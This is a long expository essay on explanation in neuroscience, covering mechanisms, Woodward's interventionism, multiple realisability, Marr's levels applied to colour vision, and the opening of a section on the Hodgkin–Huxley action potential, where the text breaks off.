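# Explanation and description in neuroscience: levels of analysis, mechanisms and multiple realisability

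## What it takes to explain a capacity

Much of neuroscience aims to explain what nervous systems enable an animal to do, such as see colour, tell where a sound comes from or remember a place. Researchers produce equations that fit their recordings, measurements of brain activity that rises and falls with behaviour, and diagrams of which cells connect to which. Neuroscientists and philosophers of science have argued for decades about when such results explain an ability and when they only describe it. They disagree about how much physical detail an explanation needs, what shows that one thing in the brain causes another, and whether it matters if different brains do the same job in different ways. Arithmetic is an easier place to start than the brain because we can see every step.

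### Three ways to multiply 2 by 3

A slide rule is a pair of sticks with a scale on each. Each number *n* is marked at a distance from the left end proportional to its logarithm, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition: log(*ab*) = log *a* + log *b*. To multiply 2 by 3, the user slides the upper stick until its 1 is over the 2 on the lower stick, then reads the number on the lower stick under the upper 3. That number is 6, because the lengths for 2 and 3 add up to 0.301 + 0.477 = 0.778, the logarithm of 6.

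Someone with a pencil can get the same answer by writing down 2 three times and adding: 2 + 2 = 4, 4 + 2 = 6. Someone who learned the times table at school remembers that 2 × 3 = 6.

All three have the same capacity. A capacity is something a system can do, stated as a relation between conditions and results. Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, models the idea on ordinary dispositions such as solubility. Salt is soluble if it would dissolve when put in water, other things being equal. Similarly, a system can multiply if, given numerals for two numbers, it returns a numeral for their product. This definition doesn't specify whether the system uses sticks, a pencil or memory. Stating a capacity exactly can itself be difficult, and Cummins gives understanding Chinese as an example.

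The three differ in their mechanisms. A mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce the capacity. The slide rule's parts are its sticks and scales, its activity is sliding, and its organisation lies mostly in the spacing of the marks. If the marks were evenly spaced, the same two sticks would add instead of multiply. The entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile with a mantle clock. The pile's mass is just the sum of the masses of its grains, so swapping equal grains around doesn't change it, whereas a clock with its parts swapped around is no longer a clock.

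The equation *z* = *xy* also gives 6 when *x* is 2 and *y* is 3. It is a phenomenological model, which reproduces what a system does without describing how its parts do it. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, call this a "phenomenal model". They quote a definition that says such a model covers a mechanism's inputs, its outputs and whatever modulates it, but not the causal structure inside.

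Multiple realisation occurs when relevantly different mechanisms actually produce the same capacity, as when people multiply with a slide rule, a pencil or the times table. Not every difference is relevant. A boxwood slide rule and a plastic one are made of different materials, but both add lengths on a logarithmic scale, so it would be odd to count them as two mechanisms for multiplying. It is much harder to tell which differences are relevant in brains than in slide rules.

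### What the answers leave open

An observer who sees only the problems and the answers can predict every answer with *z* = *xy*. But the predictions would be just as accurate whichever of the three methods produced the answers, so correct predictions, however many, give the observer no reason to favour one method over the others.

Adding parts to the model does not fix this by itself. Craver (2006) points out in *When mechanistic models explain* that two sticks with logarithmic scales, which make up a slide rule, can simulate human skill at multiplication, "but that is not how most humans multiply". The slide rule is a how-possibly model of human multiplication because its parts could produce the capacity, whereas a how-actually model describes the parts that do produce it.

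So the observer has to look at something other than the answers, such as timing. Cummins imagines a machine that multiplies by successive addition, so it takes twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12. A machine that uses the partial products of school arithmetic shows no such doubling, because its time goes up in steps with the number of digits in the multiplier. Cummins calls the doubling an "effect", a by-product of how the first machine exercises its capacity. No one would construct a theory just to explain this effect, but it can distinguish two theories that predict the same answers. Timing can also mislead, because a third machine might calculate how long an adder would take and time its answers to match. To detect this, Cummins suggests trying to knock out the timing while leaving the multiplication intact, or feeding the machine very large numbers, where the mimicry may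 break down.

Tampering is often even more informative, because methods that depend on different parts produce different errors. Pushing the slide one millimetre too far on a 25-centimetre rule makes every answer about 0.9 per cent too large, whatever the numbers. If the person with the pencil adds one 2 too many, 2 × 3 comes out as 8. A child taught that 2 × 3 is 7 will get that answer wrong but still give 8 for 2 × 4.

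### Why prediction is not explanation

Philosophers of science once held that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. In the deductive-nomological model, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948, a scientist explains an event by deducing it from laws of nature and the initial conditions. The same deduction, made before the event, would have predicted it.

The barometer is a standard example of prediction without explanation. When its reading falls, a storm is likely to follow, but the reading does not cause the storm. A drop in air pressure causes both, and Siegel and Craver remark that the storm would arrive even if someone pulverised every barometer. Cummins gives the example of the tides, which people predicted from tables for centuries. Newton explained the tides, but his explanation did not improve the predictions. Explanation is also possible without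 prediction. Physicists understand falling leaves reasonably well but have no hope of predicting where a particular leaf will land.

The barometer reading does not explain the storm because it is only correlated with it. The equation *z* = *xy* does not explain how someone multiplies because it only restates the capacity to be explained. Molière mocked doctors for this mistake by having them say that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive virtue".

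Siegel and Craver use the example of a balloon to distinguish the two faults. Anna warms the balloon with a hair dryer and it pops. The ideal gas law, *pV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. It helps to explain the pop because Anna can make the balloon swell by changing the temperature. But the law does not explain why gases expand when they get hotter, because it only states precisely that they do. An explanation of that has to bring in the molecules. This seems right, and it means that we cannot judge whether an equation is explanatory without knowing what it is supposed to explain.

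### Woodward's test

In 2003 the philosopher James Woodward proposed a test that shows why a barometer reading doesn't explain a storm. An explanation has to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, which ask what would have happened to the result if some factor had taken another value. The answers also have to hold under intervention, when a variable is changed from outside in such a way that any effect on another variable comes through the first.

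That last clause needs care, because many manipulations violate it. Call the variable under manipulation *X*, the variable that may respond *Y*, and the intervention *I*. Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock set four conditions, which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* in roughly this form:

1. *I* alone fixes the value of *X*, and cuts *X* off from its usual causes.
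2. *I* does not affect *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*. A drug trial breaks this condition if the mere act of receiving a pill makes patients better.
3. *I* does not itself result from something that affects *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*. An experimenter who checks the air pressure and then sets the barometer dial to match breaks this one, and the dial will go on "predicting" storms.
4. *I* leaves the other causes of *Y* as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from *I* through *X* to *Y*.

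The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for the difference between seeing a value and setting it. Storms are more likely when a barometer reads low, so P(storm | low) is higher than P(storm). Forcing the needle down doesn't change the chance of a storm, so P(storm | do(low)) equals P(storm).

The same gap can open between two sets of equations that fit the data equally well. Let *X* be the strength of a stimulus, *Y* the firing rate of some neurons and *Z* the size of the animal's response, with *U* and *V* standing for influences nobody measured. Suppose that

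*Y* = 2*X* + *U*  and  *Z* = *X* + 3*Y* + *V*.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives *Z* = 7*X* + *W*, where *W* = 3*U* + *V*. A researcher can pair the equation for *Y* with either equation for *Z*. Both pairs imply the same correlations among stimulus, firing and response, so finding out which is right requires changing the firing rate, not just recording more data. If an experimenter intervenes to raise the firing rate by one unit, the original pair, read as causal claims, implies that the response grows by three units, while the rewritten pair implies that it does not change.

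Critics call this circular because the definition of an intervention uses causal terms. The test does presuppose the idea of a cause, but the four conditions concern causal links other than the one between *X* and *Y*, and experimenters can often check those links first. The test is also less strict about laws than the old model. Hitchcock and Woodward require only that a generalisation continue to hold under the interventions that test it, so it can have exceptions.

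Craver defends mechanistic explanations on the grounds that they let us answer more what-if questions. The equation *z* = *xy* can be used to work out how a slide rule's answer changes if an input goes from 3 to 4, but not what happens if the slide slips. Someone who knows how the slide rule works can predict that. An account of the parts shows when the relation between input and output would change or break down, which anyone hoping to repair or control the system also needs to know.

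Woodward's test does not by itself show whether more physical detail makes an explanation better. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, observes that psychological or social variables can pass the test just as fine-grained physical ones can, so explanations in those terms are legitimate. But nothing in the early versions of the theory shows that they are ever better than physical explanations. A separate line of argument, older than Woodward's work, was supposed to show why psychologists should not wait for the physical details.

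### Putnam's argument and Fodor's extension

In the 1950s some philosophers proposed that sensations are brain processes, in the way that water is H₂O. Hilary Putnam replied in a 1967 paper, which he later reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (1975). He argued that if pain is a brain state, there must be some physical-chemical state that an organism with a suitable brain is in exactly when it is in pain. The brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be capable of that state, and any physically possible creature that cannot feel pain must be incapable of it. Because the theory covers every psychological state, it is false if even one, such as hunger, goes with different physical states in a mammal and an octopus.

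To realise a mental kind such as pain or hunger is, roughly, to be the physical state that makes it present in a given creature. In those terms the argument has two premises and a conclusion, here adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*:

1. Distinct physical kinds can realise at least some mental kinds.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realise a mental kind, that mental kind is not identical to any one of them.
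3. Therefore, at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Putnam presented the first premise as an empirical claim. He thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that some state like hunger would turn out to have different physical correlates in different animals, but he conceded that evolution might have produced the same correlates in all of them. He noted that the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately and from different kinds of cells, but ended up with almost the same structure.

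His own proposal was that pain is a functional state. Such states can be described by a table that lists, for each state an organism can be in and each set of sensory inputs, the probabilities of its next state and of its movements. The table specifies what each state does but not what it consists of, much as the instruction "multiply" doesn't specify whether to use sticks or pencils.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from psychology to every science other than basic physics. He argued against a strict idea of reduction. Suppose a special science has a law that events of kind S₁ cause events of kind S₂. Reducing that law to physics in this strict sense requires a physical law that events of kind P₁ cause events of kind P₂, plus two "bridge laws" that tie S₁ to P₁ and S₂ to P₂.

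Fodor's example is Gresham's law in economics, the principle that bad money drives out good. The law is about monetary exchanges, which people have made with strings of wampum, dollar bills and signatures on cheques. Fodor accepts that each exchange is a physical event. But a physical description that covered all of them would be a long list joined by "or", and he denies that such a list picks out a natural kind, meaning a class of things that figures in a science's laws. Joining laws with "or" does not make a new law. It is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and a law that friction makes heat, but it is not a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction makes either carbohydrates or heat.

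Fodor suspected that psychology stands to neurology as economics stands to physics. The nervous system may well reach the same psychological end "by a wide variety of neurological means", and if it does, attempts to pair each psychological function with one neural structure will fail. He said these reasons were not conclusive, because the question is ultimately empirical. He still saw a large role for the physical sciences, since he thought the point of reduction is to describe the physical mechanisms by which events conform to the laws of the special sciences, and that those mechanisms can vary from case to case.

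### Actual and possible mechanisms

Both arguments mix claims about what happens with claims about what could happen, and the two kinds of claim need quite different evidence. Multiple realisation is actual variety in what a capacity depends on. *Multiple Realizability* (Polger, 2024) gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. Multiple realisability is the possibility of such variety, whether or not it occurs, as in Polger's example of a future in which silicon chips store some of a person's memories.

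If identities hold necessarily, as some philosophers think, then the mere possibility of pain without a given brain state shows that pain is not that brain state. Such possibilities are much less useful to a neuroscientist, because the fact that a chip could store memories is no evidence about how a bee stores them. A claim of actual multiple realisation needs evidence that the systems share one capacity and that their mechanisms differ in a way that matters to it. Putnam's later critics have challenged such claims on both points.

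Anyone who offers a finding about the brain as the explanation of a capacity therefore needs to establish which level the explanation belongs to, what evidence there is of causation, and how many mechanisms can produce the capacity. The explanation might concern the problem the animal solves, the circuit that solves it or the molecules in the circuit. David Marr, and later Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski, proposed schemes for sorting such levels. Recordings alone may fit several causal explanations, so it matters whether anyone has intervened and whether the intervention met Woodward's conditions. If two species, two individuals or one animal at two different times produce the capacity in different ways, an account that is correct for one case may be wrong for the other.

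## Colour vision: Churchland and Sejnowski's levels at work

Neuroscientists usually use David Marr's terms when they argue about how much physical detail an explanation needs. Marr was a British neuroscientist who wrote theories of the cerebellum and the cerebral cortex before he turned to vision. In his posthumous book *Vision* (1982), he distinguished three levels at which we must understand any machine that processes information. He illustrated them mainly with a supermarket cash register.

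### Marr's three levels

The computational level describes what a machine does and why. A cash register adds, rather than multiplies, because of what people expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, neither does splitting them into two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. These four conditions are not quite enough to define addition, although Marr thought they were. Taking the cube root of the sum of the cubes also meets all four, and a shop that did so would charge about £1.26 for two £1 items. If we add the condition that an extra penny item always adds a penny to the bill, addition is the only function left for prices in whole pence. Marr's form of argument still works after this correction. It starts from facts about the task and works out which function the machine has to compute.

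The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and what procedure turns one into the other. A cash register might use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits and carry. The implementation level covers the physical parts. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, mentions that the digits could be represented by positions on a ten-notch metal wheel or by electrical states in a circuit. Multiplying with a slide rule, a pencil or a times table uses a different algorithm in each case for the same computation. A boxwood slide rule and a plastic one are two implementations of the same algorithm.

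Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". Each level leaves many options open at the level below, so he thought researchers could largely work out what a system computes without knowing its algorithm, and work out the algorithm without knowing the hardware. He also gave priority to the computational level. He wrote that studying perception through neurons alone is like "trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers", because the shape of a feather makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics.

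Marr did not think every phenomenon needs explaining at all three levels. People can match any colour with a suitable mixture of three primary lights, and he attributed this mainly to hardware, because the eye has three kinds of cone, the receptor cells for daylight vision. The Necker cube, by contrast, is a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, and few people would accept an explanation of the flipping that left out the two cubes the drawing could depict.

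### Three meanings of "level"

The philosopher Patricia Churchland and the computational neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski argued in *Perspectives on Cognitive Neuroscience*, a 1988 article in *Science*, that researchers use "level" for three different things. Levels of analysis are Marr's three kinds of question. Levels of organisation are structures of different sizes, from molecules and synapses (the junctions between neurons) through single neurons and networks to maps and whole systems. A map here is a sheet of cells in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of, say, the visual field.

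Levels of processing are positions along the route from the sense organs. Churchland and Sejnowski measured these positions by the number of synapses a signal has crossed. In vision, the signal starts in the cones and then reaches the retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. From there it goes to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay deep in the brain, and then to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. The order is only rough, because later areas also send fibres back to earlier ones.

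The three schemes divide up the visual system in different ways. A cone and a cortical neuron are both single cells, so they are at the same level of organisation, but they are several processing steps apart. Marr's questions apply to both.

### Can anyone find the algorithm without the brain?

Churchland and Sejnowski's main quarrel with Marr was over independence. Churchland, Koch and Sejnowski, in *What Is Computational Neuroscience?*, argue that his doctrine runs together a formal claim and a claim about discovery. Their argument goes roughly like this:

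1. An algorithm is a formal procedure, so its specification mentions no physical parts such as vacuum tubes or calcium ions.
2. The same algorithm can therefore run on machines with different architectures.
3. Many different algorithms can compute the same function, however, and they differ greatly in speed, size and efficiency.
4. Finding out which one a particular machine uses takes evidence about that machine.
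5. So the fact that the brain's algorithm could run elsewhere is no reason to think that anyone can discover it without studying the brain.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, and a follower of Marr could reply that behaviour and good engineering narrow the choice of algorithm enough. Churchland and colleagues think there are far too many possible algorithms for that. They also point out that evolution can only modify what is already there, so a brain may use a solution that no engineer would choose.

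Speed gives them a more specific reason. Events in neurons take milliseconds, whereas events in silicon chips take nanoseconds. If an animal has half a second to react to a predator, its brain can fit in at most 500 one-millisecond steps in sequence, while a chip could fit in 500 million. To recognise the predator in time, the brain must do a great deal in parallel, which rules out many procedures that would work on a chip.

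Marr's own work fits this argument better than his stated principle does. Sejnowski (1991), in *David Marr*, observes that biological considerations come into *Vision* on almost every page. Marr and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio published two algorithms for working out depth from the slight differences between the two eyes' images. The 1976 version was a network that settled gradually into an answer, and Marr came to think this too slow, given how fast people interpret most images. The 1979 version was much faster. The computational theory stayed the same, which supports separating it from the algorithm. But Marr needed facts about real visual systems to choose between the algorithms, although in this case the facts were mostly about how people see, not about neurons.

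Churchland and colleagues do not recommend working only from the bottom up either. Some properties belong to networks rather than single cells, so knowing every neuron in full detail would not be enough to explain how the brain works. A model that was perfect in every detail might also be as hard to understand as the brain.

### More than one level of implementation

Marr's scheme also has a single level for hardware, but the nervous system has hardware of many sizes. Churchland and colleagues say we can ask what each structure contributes to the larger one it belongs to. If each level of organisation has its own task, it probably also has its own algorithm and implementation. For example, a retinal ganglion cell may have the task of signalling the difference in activity between two kinds of cone. It becomes more active when one kind is active and less active when the other is, and synapses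 implement this process. Each synapse also has a task and a way of performing it, which molecules implement.

Churchland and Sejnowski's best example is the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends along its fibre. Whether it counts as implementation or computation depends on the level the researcher is studying. For someone studying how neurons communicate, only the occurrence of a pulse matters, and the action potential is the physical implementation of this yes-or-no signal. For someone studying how ions move across the cell's membrane, the same pulse is the outcome of a computation, because it depends on how the cell combines signals from many sources.

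McClamrock attributes this to a confusion between two changes that happen together when we move from Marr's computational level to his algorithmic level. We break the system into smaller parts, and we stop describing those parts by their role in the whole. The two changes can also happen separately. A valve in a carburettor is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them, and someone who learns which it is learns its role without looking at anything larger or smaller. McClamrock concludes that Marr's levels are three kinds of question that we can ask at any level of organisation, and that only research can show how many levels of organisation the brain has. This seems to be the best way to keep Marr's distinction, though it gives up the idea that each kind of question belongs to a single level of organisation.

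Churchland and colleagues admit that researchers draw the boundaries between levels of organisation partly to suit their techniques and may have drawn them in the wrong places. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, a recent paper on the physical traces of memory, treats circuits and networks as simplified models of structures that overlap and interact across several scales, and casts doubt on whether they form a neat hierarchy of parts within parts.

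### Three receptors and opponent colours

Churchland and Sejnowski used colour vision as their case study because research on it had moved back and forth between behaviour and physiology for almost two centuries. In 1802 the English physician and physicist Thomas Young proposed that the eye has three kinds of colour receptor. He reasoned that no point on the retina could hold a separate receptor for every shade in the spectrum, so the eye had to have a few kinds whose responses combine.

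Colour vision needs more than one kind of cone because a single cone cannot distinguish colour from brightness. *Sex and vision II*, a study of how single-wavelength lights look to men and women, explains that a cone signals only how fast it is absorbing photons, and that all information about a photon's wavelength is lost once the cone has absorbed it. Suppose one kind of cone absorbs 10 per cent of the photons in an orange light and 5 per cent of those in a green light. Then 100 orange photons have the same effect on it as 200 green ones. Another kind, which absorbs 4 per cent of the orange photons and 8 per cent of the green, would absorb 4 of those orange photons and 16 of the green. The visual system can therefore tell the lights apart by comparing signals from the two kinds of cone.

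With three kinds of cone, the eye reduces any light to three numbers. Lights with different spectra look identical if they produce the same three numbers, so three primaries are enough to match any colour. Young's question was about implementation, and the answer lies in single cells and their pigments, at the first stage of processing. Yet for more than 150 years the evidence came mainly from people matching colours. Researchers did not measure the light that individual cones absorb until the 1960s.

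The German physiologist Ewald Hering based his theory of colour vision on how colours look. Nobody sees a reddish green or a yellowish blue, although reddish blues and yellowish greens are common. In the 1870s he proposed that the visual system represents colour in three opposed pairs: red against green, blue against yellow, and black against white. For decades, many scientists treated this as a rival to Young's theory.

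Recordings from monkeys showed how there could be truth in both. Some cells in the retina and the LGN become more active when one kind of cone absorbs light and less active when another does. If *L*, *M* and *S* stand for the responses of the cones most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths, the later cells carry something like

*L* + *M*,  *L* − *M*  and  *S* − (*L* + *M*).

This recoding need not lose any information, since adding *L* + *M* to *L* − *M* gives 2*L*, and the other two cone responses can be recovered just as easily. Young was right about the cones, and Hering about cells a couple of synapses further on, which represent colour by opposition.

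Hering's question was about representation, which puts it at Marr's algorithmic level, and physiologists answered it by recording from single cells. Their answer also suggests why an eye would use an opponent code. *L* and *M* cones are sensitive to largely the same wavelengths, so their responses to most lights are nearly equal, and sending both at full strength would mostly send the same information twice. This reason is computational, but nobody could have given it without knowing how much the sensitivities of the two cone types overlap.

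Hering got the details wrong. He thought that the ends of his two colour pairs were four "unique" hues, a red, a yellow, a green and a blue with no trace of any other colour. Unique yellow should then be the light at which the red–green signal is zero. *Sex and vision II* reports that the wavelengths at which opponent cells give no net response do not match the unique hues. *Multiplicative modulations enhance diversity of hue-selective cells* describes the early code as *L* cones against *M* cones and *S* cones against both, which is not the same as red against green and blue against yellow. The cells oppose signals from different cones, but some later process must produce the hues that people see.

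Researchers have not settled where this happens or whether the unique hues are special at all. *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex* points out that people differ considerably in which lights they pick as unique hues, and raises the possibility that the importance of these hues is learned. In *A neural signature of the unique hues*, Forder, Bosten and colleagues (2017) found that one component of the electrical response recorded at the scalp, about 230 milliseconds after a colour appeared, peaked earlier for unique hues than for the hues in between. They place this signal after perception itself, so it could reflect language or experience as easily as inborn wiring, and a correlation in timing cannot show what makes the hues look pure. In *Uncovering the neural representations of color appearance*, Ambati, Narhi-Martinez and colleagues (May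 2026) still described the mechanisms behind colour appearance as not fully understood.

### Colour constancy

The colour a person sees at one point in the visual field depends on the surroundings as well as on the three cone responses at that point. A red apple looks red at noon and under a yellowish lamp, although the light that reaches the eye is quite different. In demonstrations with patchworks of coloured paper, Edwin Land adjusted his projectors so that a green patch sent the eye the same mixture of wavelengths that a red patch had sent before. Observers still saw the patch as green, but not when all the surrounding patches were hidden.

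The computational problem is that the eye receives only the light *I* coming from a surface, and *I* = *E* × *R*, where *E* is the illumination and *R* is the surface's reflectance, the fraction of the light it reflects. A value of 40 might come from a surface that reflects 80 per cent of a light of strength 50, or from one that reflects 40 per cent of a light of strength 100. The University of Basel's *Three Levels of Analyses*, a course page that applies Marr's scheme to colour vision, calls the problem "inherently underdetermined".

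In 1971 Land and his colleague John McCann proposed an algorithm that relies on the fact that illumination usually changes gradually across a scene, whereas reflectance changes abruptly at the edges of objects. A simplified version takes the ratio of the light at each point to the light at the previous point, discards ratios close to 1 as changes in illumination, and keeps the others as changes in reflectance.

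Suppose the illumination at four points along a wall is 100, 90, 81 and 72.9, and halfway along the paint changes from a reflectance of 0.8 to one of 0.4. The eye receives 80, 72, 32.4 and about 29.2. The successive ratios are 0.9, 0.45 and 0.9. Discarding the two 0.9s leaves 0.45, which is close to the true ratio of 0.5, and points closer together would give a better estimate. Running the procedure separately for long, medium and short wavelengths describes each surface relative to its neighbours in a way that changes little with the lighting. The procedure assumes that lighting changes gradually, so it would misclassify the sharp edge of a shadow as a change of paint.

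Marr suggested in 1974 how neurons in the retina might carry out such a procedure. Sejnowski reports that later research did not confirm the predictions, and that recordings from single neurons made the visual cortex a more likely site for both lightness and colour constancy. Semir Zeki made the cortical recordings. In area V4, beyond V1, he found cells whose responses to a patch followed the colour a person would see rather than the wavelengths the patch reflected. Marr stopped believing that the analysis was correct for colour vision or for the retina, but he still admired its method of stating the problem before turning to neurons.

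Marr's model of the retina was therefore a how-possibly model of how the brain achieves constancy. Its failure did not refute the computational theory, since the problem is the same wherever the brain solves it. But the theory gave no indication of where to look, and it rested on the assumption that a single process achieves constancy. Later work suggests that several stages contribute, starting with the cones, which become less sensitive when the light contains more of the wavelengths they absorb.

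Few researchers would now call V4 the brain's colour area, an idea that Zeki's findings had encouraged. Regions that respond preferentially to colour have been found all along the ventral stream, the series of areas from V1 into the temporal lobe that is important for recognising objects. Many V4 cells respond to shape, and monkeys without V4 can still tell many colours apart, though they often have trouble with patterns.

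### Motion and form at equal brightness

Churchland and Sejnowski's case study also covers what happens when colour is the only difference between an object and its background. On a screen, an experimenter can adjust a red and a green until an observer judges them equally bright. If red bars then drift across a green background, they seem to slow down and may appear to stop. Depth and shape are also harder to see, although the colours remain vivid.

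A theorist who considered only the problem of detecting motion would not expect this finding. A border between red and green moves just as far as one between black and white, and an engineer building a motion detector would have no obvious reason to discard the information. The finding therefore concerns how the brain actually divides up the task of seeing. That is a computational question in Marr's sense, and it took experiments on observers and animals to raise it.

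In the late 1980s Margaret Livingstone and David Hubel proposed an answer at the level of whole pathways. Some layers of the LGN contain large cells that respond strongly to differences in brightness but only weakly to differences in colour alone. Livingstone and Hubel linked these cells to areas of the cortex that deal with motion and depth, and the layers of smaller cells to areas that deal with colour and fine form. On this view, when the colours in an image are equally bright, the motion pathway receives almost no signal.

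The perceptual effect is real, but later research has made the separation of pathways less clear. Many cells in V1 respond to both the colour and the orientation of an edge, and people appear to rely on colour borders to divide a scene into objects. Observers can still see movement at equal brightness, especially when the colours are strong. Some of the impairment may have a simpler cause than separate pathways. The sensitivities of *L* and *M* cones overlap so much that a red and a green of equal brightness produce only a small difference in either kind of cone, so the moving pattern may be faint. Experiments need to control for this faintness to support an explanation in terms of separate pathways.

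### Are Marr's levels worth keeping?

In September 2019, at a symposium in Marr's memory, the Cambridge neuroscientist Máté Lengyel and the Princeton neuroscientist Jonathan Pillow debated the three levels live. Written versions appeared in *The Journal of Physiology* in 2024. In *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience*, Lengyel (2024) argues that the levels are still valuable nearly 40 years after Marr's book. The University of Basel describes his position as pluralist because he keeps Marr's basic insight and extends it to present-day work. The entry on levels of analysis in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also defends the levels, on the practical ground that researchers cannot tell what a system computes from recordings of where and when neurons are active unless they also have a theory of what information the activity represents.

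Pillow once admired Marr's scheme and taught it, but in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework* (2024) he objects that Marr favoured the computational level and that the results have not justified this. Starting from the computational problem worked for relatively simple tasks, such as locating a sound by the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. In object recognition, Marr's approach led to what Pillow calls "dead ends of computer vision", and programs that learn from large sets of images overtook it. He adds that researchers who simply recorded from brains discovered things that no computational theory had predicted, including grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around.

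This is good evidence about research strategy. Colour vision supplies more, since nobody predicted from an analysis of motion that people would stop seeing motion when colours are equally bright. But this evidence does not show that an explanation can omit the computational level, because someone who discovers grid cells by recording still has to find out what they are for.

Pillow also thinks that the levels are much harder to separate in brains than in computers. A programmer can describe a method for sorting a list without mentioning the machine it will run on. In a network of neurons, the pattern of connections may itself be the computation, in which case there is no separate algorithm to describe. Finally, he objects that the number three is arbitrary. Marr and Poggio had listed four levels in 1976, Poggio later arrived at seven, and another author argues for two in analogue computation.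 Recurrent neural networks, artificial networks with feedback connections that many neuroscientists use as models, could go at any of Marr's levels depending on how one describes the problem.

McClamrock's reading weakens that last complaint considerably. If Marr's levels are questions, we can ask all three about a network and need not decide which level it belongs to. Pillow's objection still counts against using the levels to sort research into kinds. For that purpose he prefers to divide models into descriptive ones, which capture patterns in data, and normative ones, which identify the best solution. The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest, since Pillow does not say that the levels have no value and urges readers who have never heard of them to read Lengyel with an open mind.

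Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that each level supplies something the others leave out. Their example is a group of neurons in the brainstem that helps to control horizontal eye movements. Signals for eye velocity come in, and signals for eye position go out. Position is the integral of velocity over time:

*position now* = *starting position* + ∫ *velocity* d*t*.

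An eye that turns at 100 degrees per second for a twentieth of a second moves 5 degrees, so the neurons have to compute the distance from the speed and the duration. The computational level includes the reason they integrate rather than, say, multiply, which is that the positions and velocities of real eyes are related by integration. Bechtel and Shagrir think that most commentators miss this part of Marr's idea because they take the computational level to state only the function and forget the "why", which depends on facts outside the neurons.

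On their account, the algorithmic level adds organisation. Two components that inhibit each other can act as a switch that stays in whichever state it was last put, and a wide range of components can do this. The example they use comes from gene regulation, where the components are molecules. A list of the parts would not show that the switch works because of how they are arranged. The implementation level shows whether the actual parts meet the conditions the design requires, and it explains features of the behaviour that come from the parts themselves.

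None of this requires researchers to work at the levels separately. Bechtel and Shagrir expect findings at each level to limit what is plausible at the others, which is close to what Churchland and colleagues wanted. Bechtel and Shagrir also think Marr was too confident that facts about the environment would make the task obvious, and warn that researchers who misidentify the task will also get their explanations wrong. The task of colour vision is still open to argument. In Land's algorithm, the task is to recover the reflectance of surfaces, while the University of Basel's page suggests that colour helps animals tell ripe fruit from unripe. An animal could do that quite well with only a rough estimate of reflectance.

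## The action potential: an equation before its mechanism

In 1952 the Cambridge physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a set of equations that reproduced the action potential, or nerve impulse, in fine detail. Researchers identified the molecules that produce it only decades later. The case is now the standard example in debates about whether an equation can explain something before its mechanism is known, and philosophers still disagree about what these equations explained.

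### The nerve impulse

A neuron's membrane separates two salt solutions, with more sodium ions outside the cell and more potassium ions inside. At rest, the inside is about 60 to 70 millivolts (mV) negative relative to the outside. During an impulse, the voltage rises to about +35 mV, then drops to slightly below its resting value, all within a few milliseconds.

Each kind of ion has an equilibrium potential, the voltage at which the electrical force on the ion exactly balances its tendency to diffuse from where it is concentrated to where it is scarce. For sodium and potassium at 20°C, the Nernst equation gives

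*E* = 58 × log₁₀(concentration outside ÷ concentration inside) mV.

Brown, in *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers*, gives the squid's equilibrium potentials as −89 mV for potassium (from concentrations of 10 units outside and 345 inside) and +46 mV for sodium (450 outside and 72 inside). The voltage moves towards the equilibrium potential of whichever ion crosses the membrane most easily. A cell whose membrane lets through mainly potassium will therefore be strongly negative inside, and will swing positive if the membrane suddenly admits sodium.

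The German physiologist Julius Bernstein proposed in 1902 that the membrane loses its selectivity during an impulse, which would bring the voltage to about zero. In 1939 Hodgkin and Huxley put an electrode inside the giant axon of a squid, a nerve fibre about half a millimetre wide, and saw the voltage go well past zero. Hodgkin and Bernard Katz later varied the sodium in the sea water around the axon. If the impulse peaks near sodium's equilibrium potential, halving the sodium outside should lower the peak by 58 × log₁₀2, or about 17 mV. They reduced sodium to 71, 50 and 33 per cent of normal, and Brown reports that the peak fell roughly as the Nernst equation predicts, though it fell further than predicted at low concentrations.

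### Holding the voltage still

These results showed that sodium drives the rise of the impulse, but not how the membrane lets sodium in. This is hard to work out because the membrane's voltage and its permeability to sodium affect each other. When the inside of the axon becomes less negative (depolarisation), the membrane becomes more permeable to sodium, which enters and depolarises the axon further. Because of this feedback, a recording of an impulse cannot show how permeability depends on voltage.

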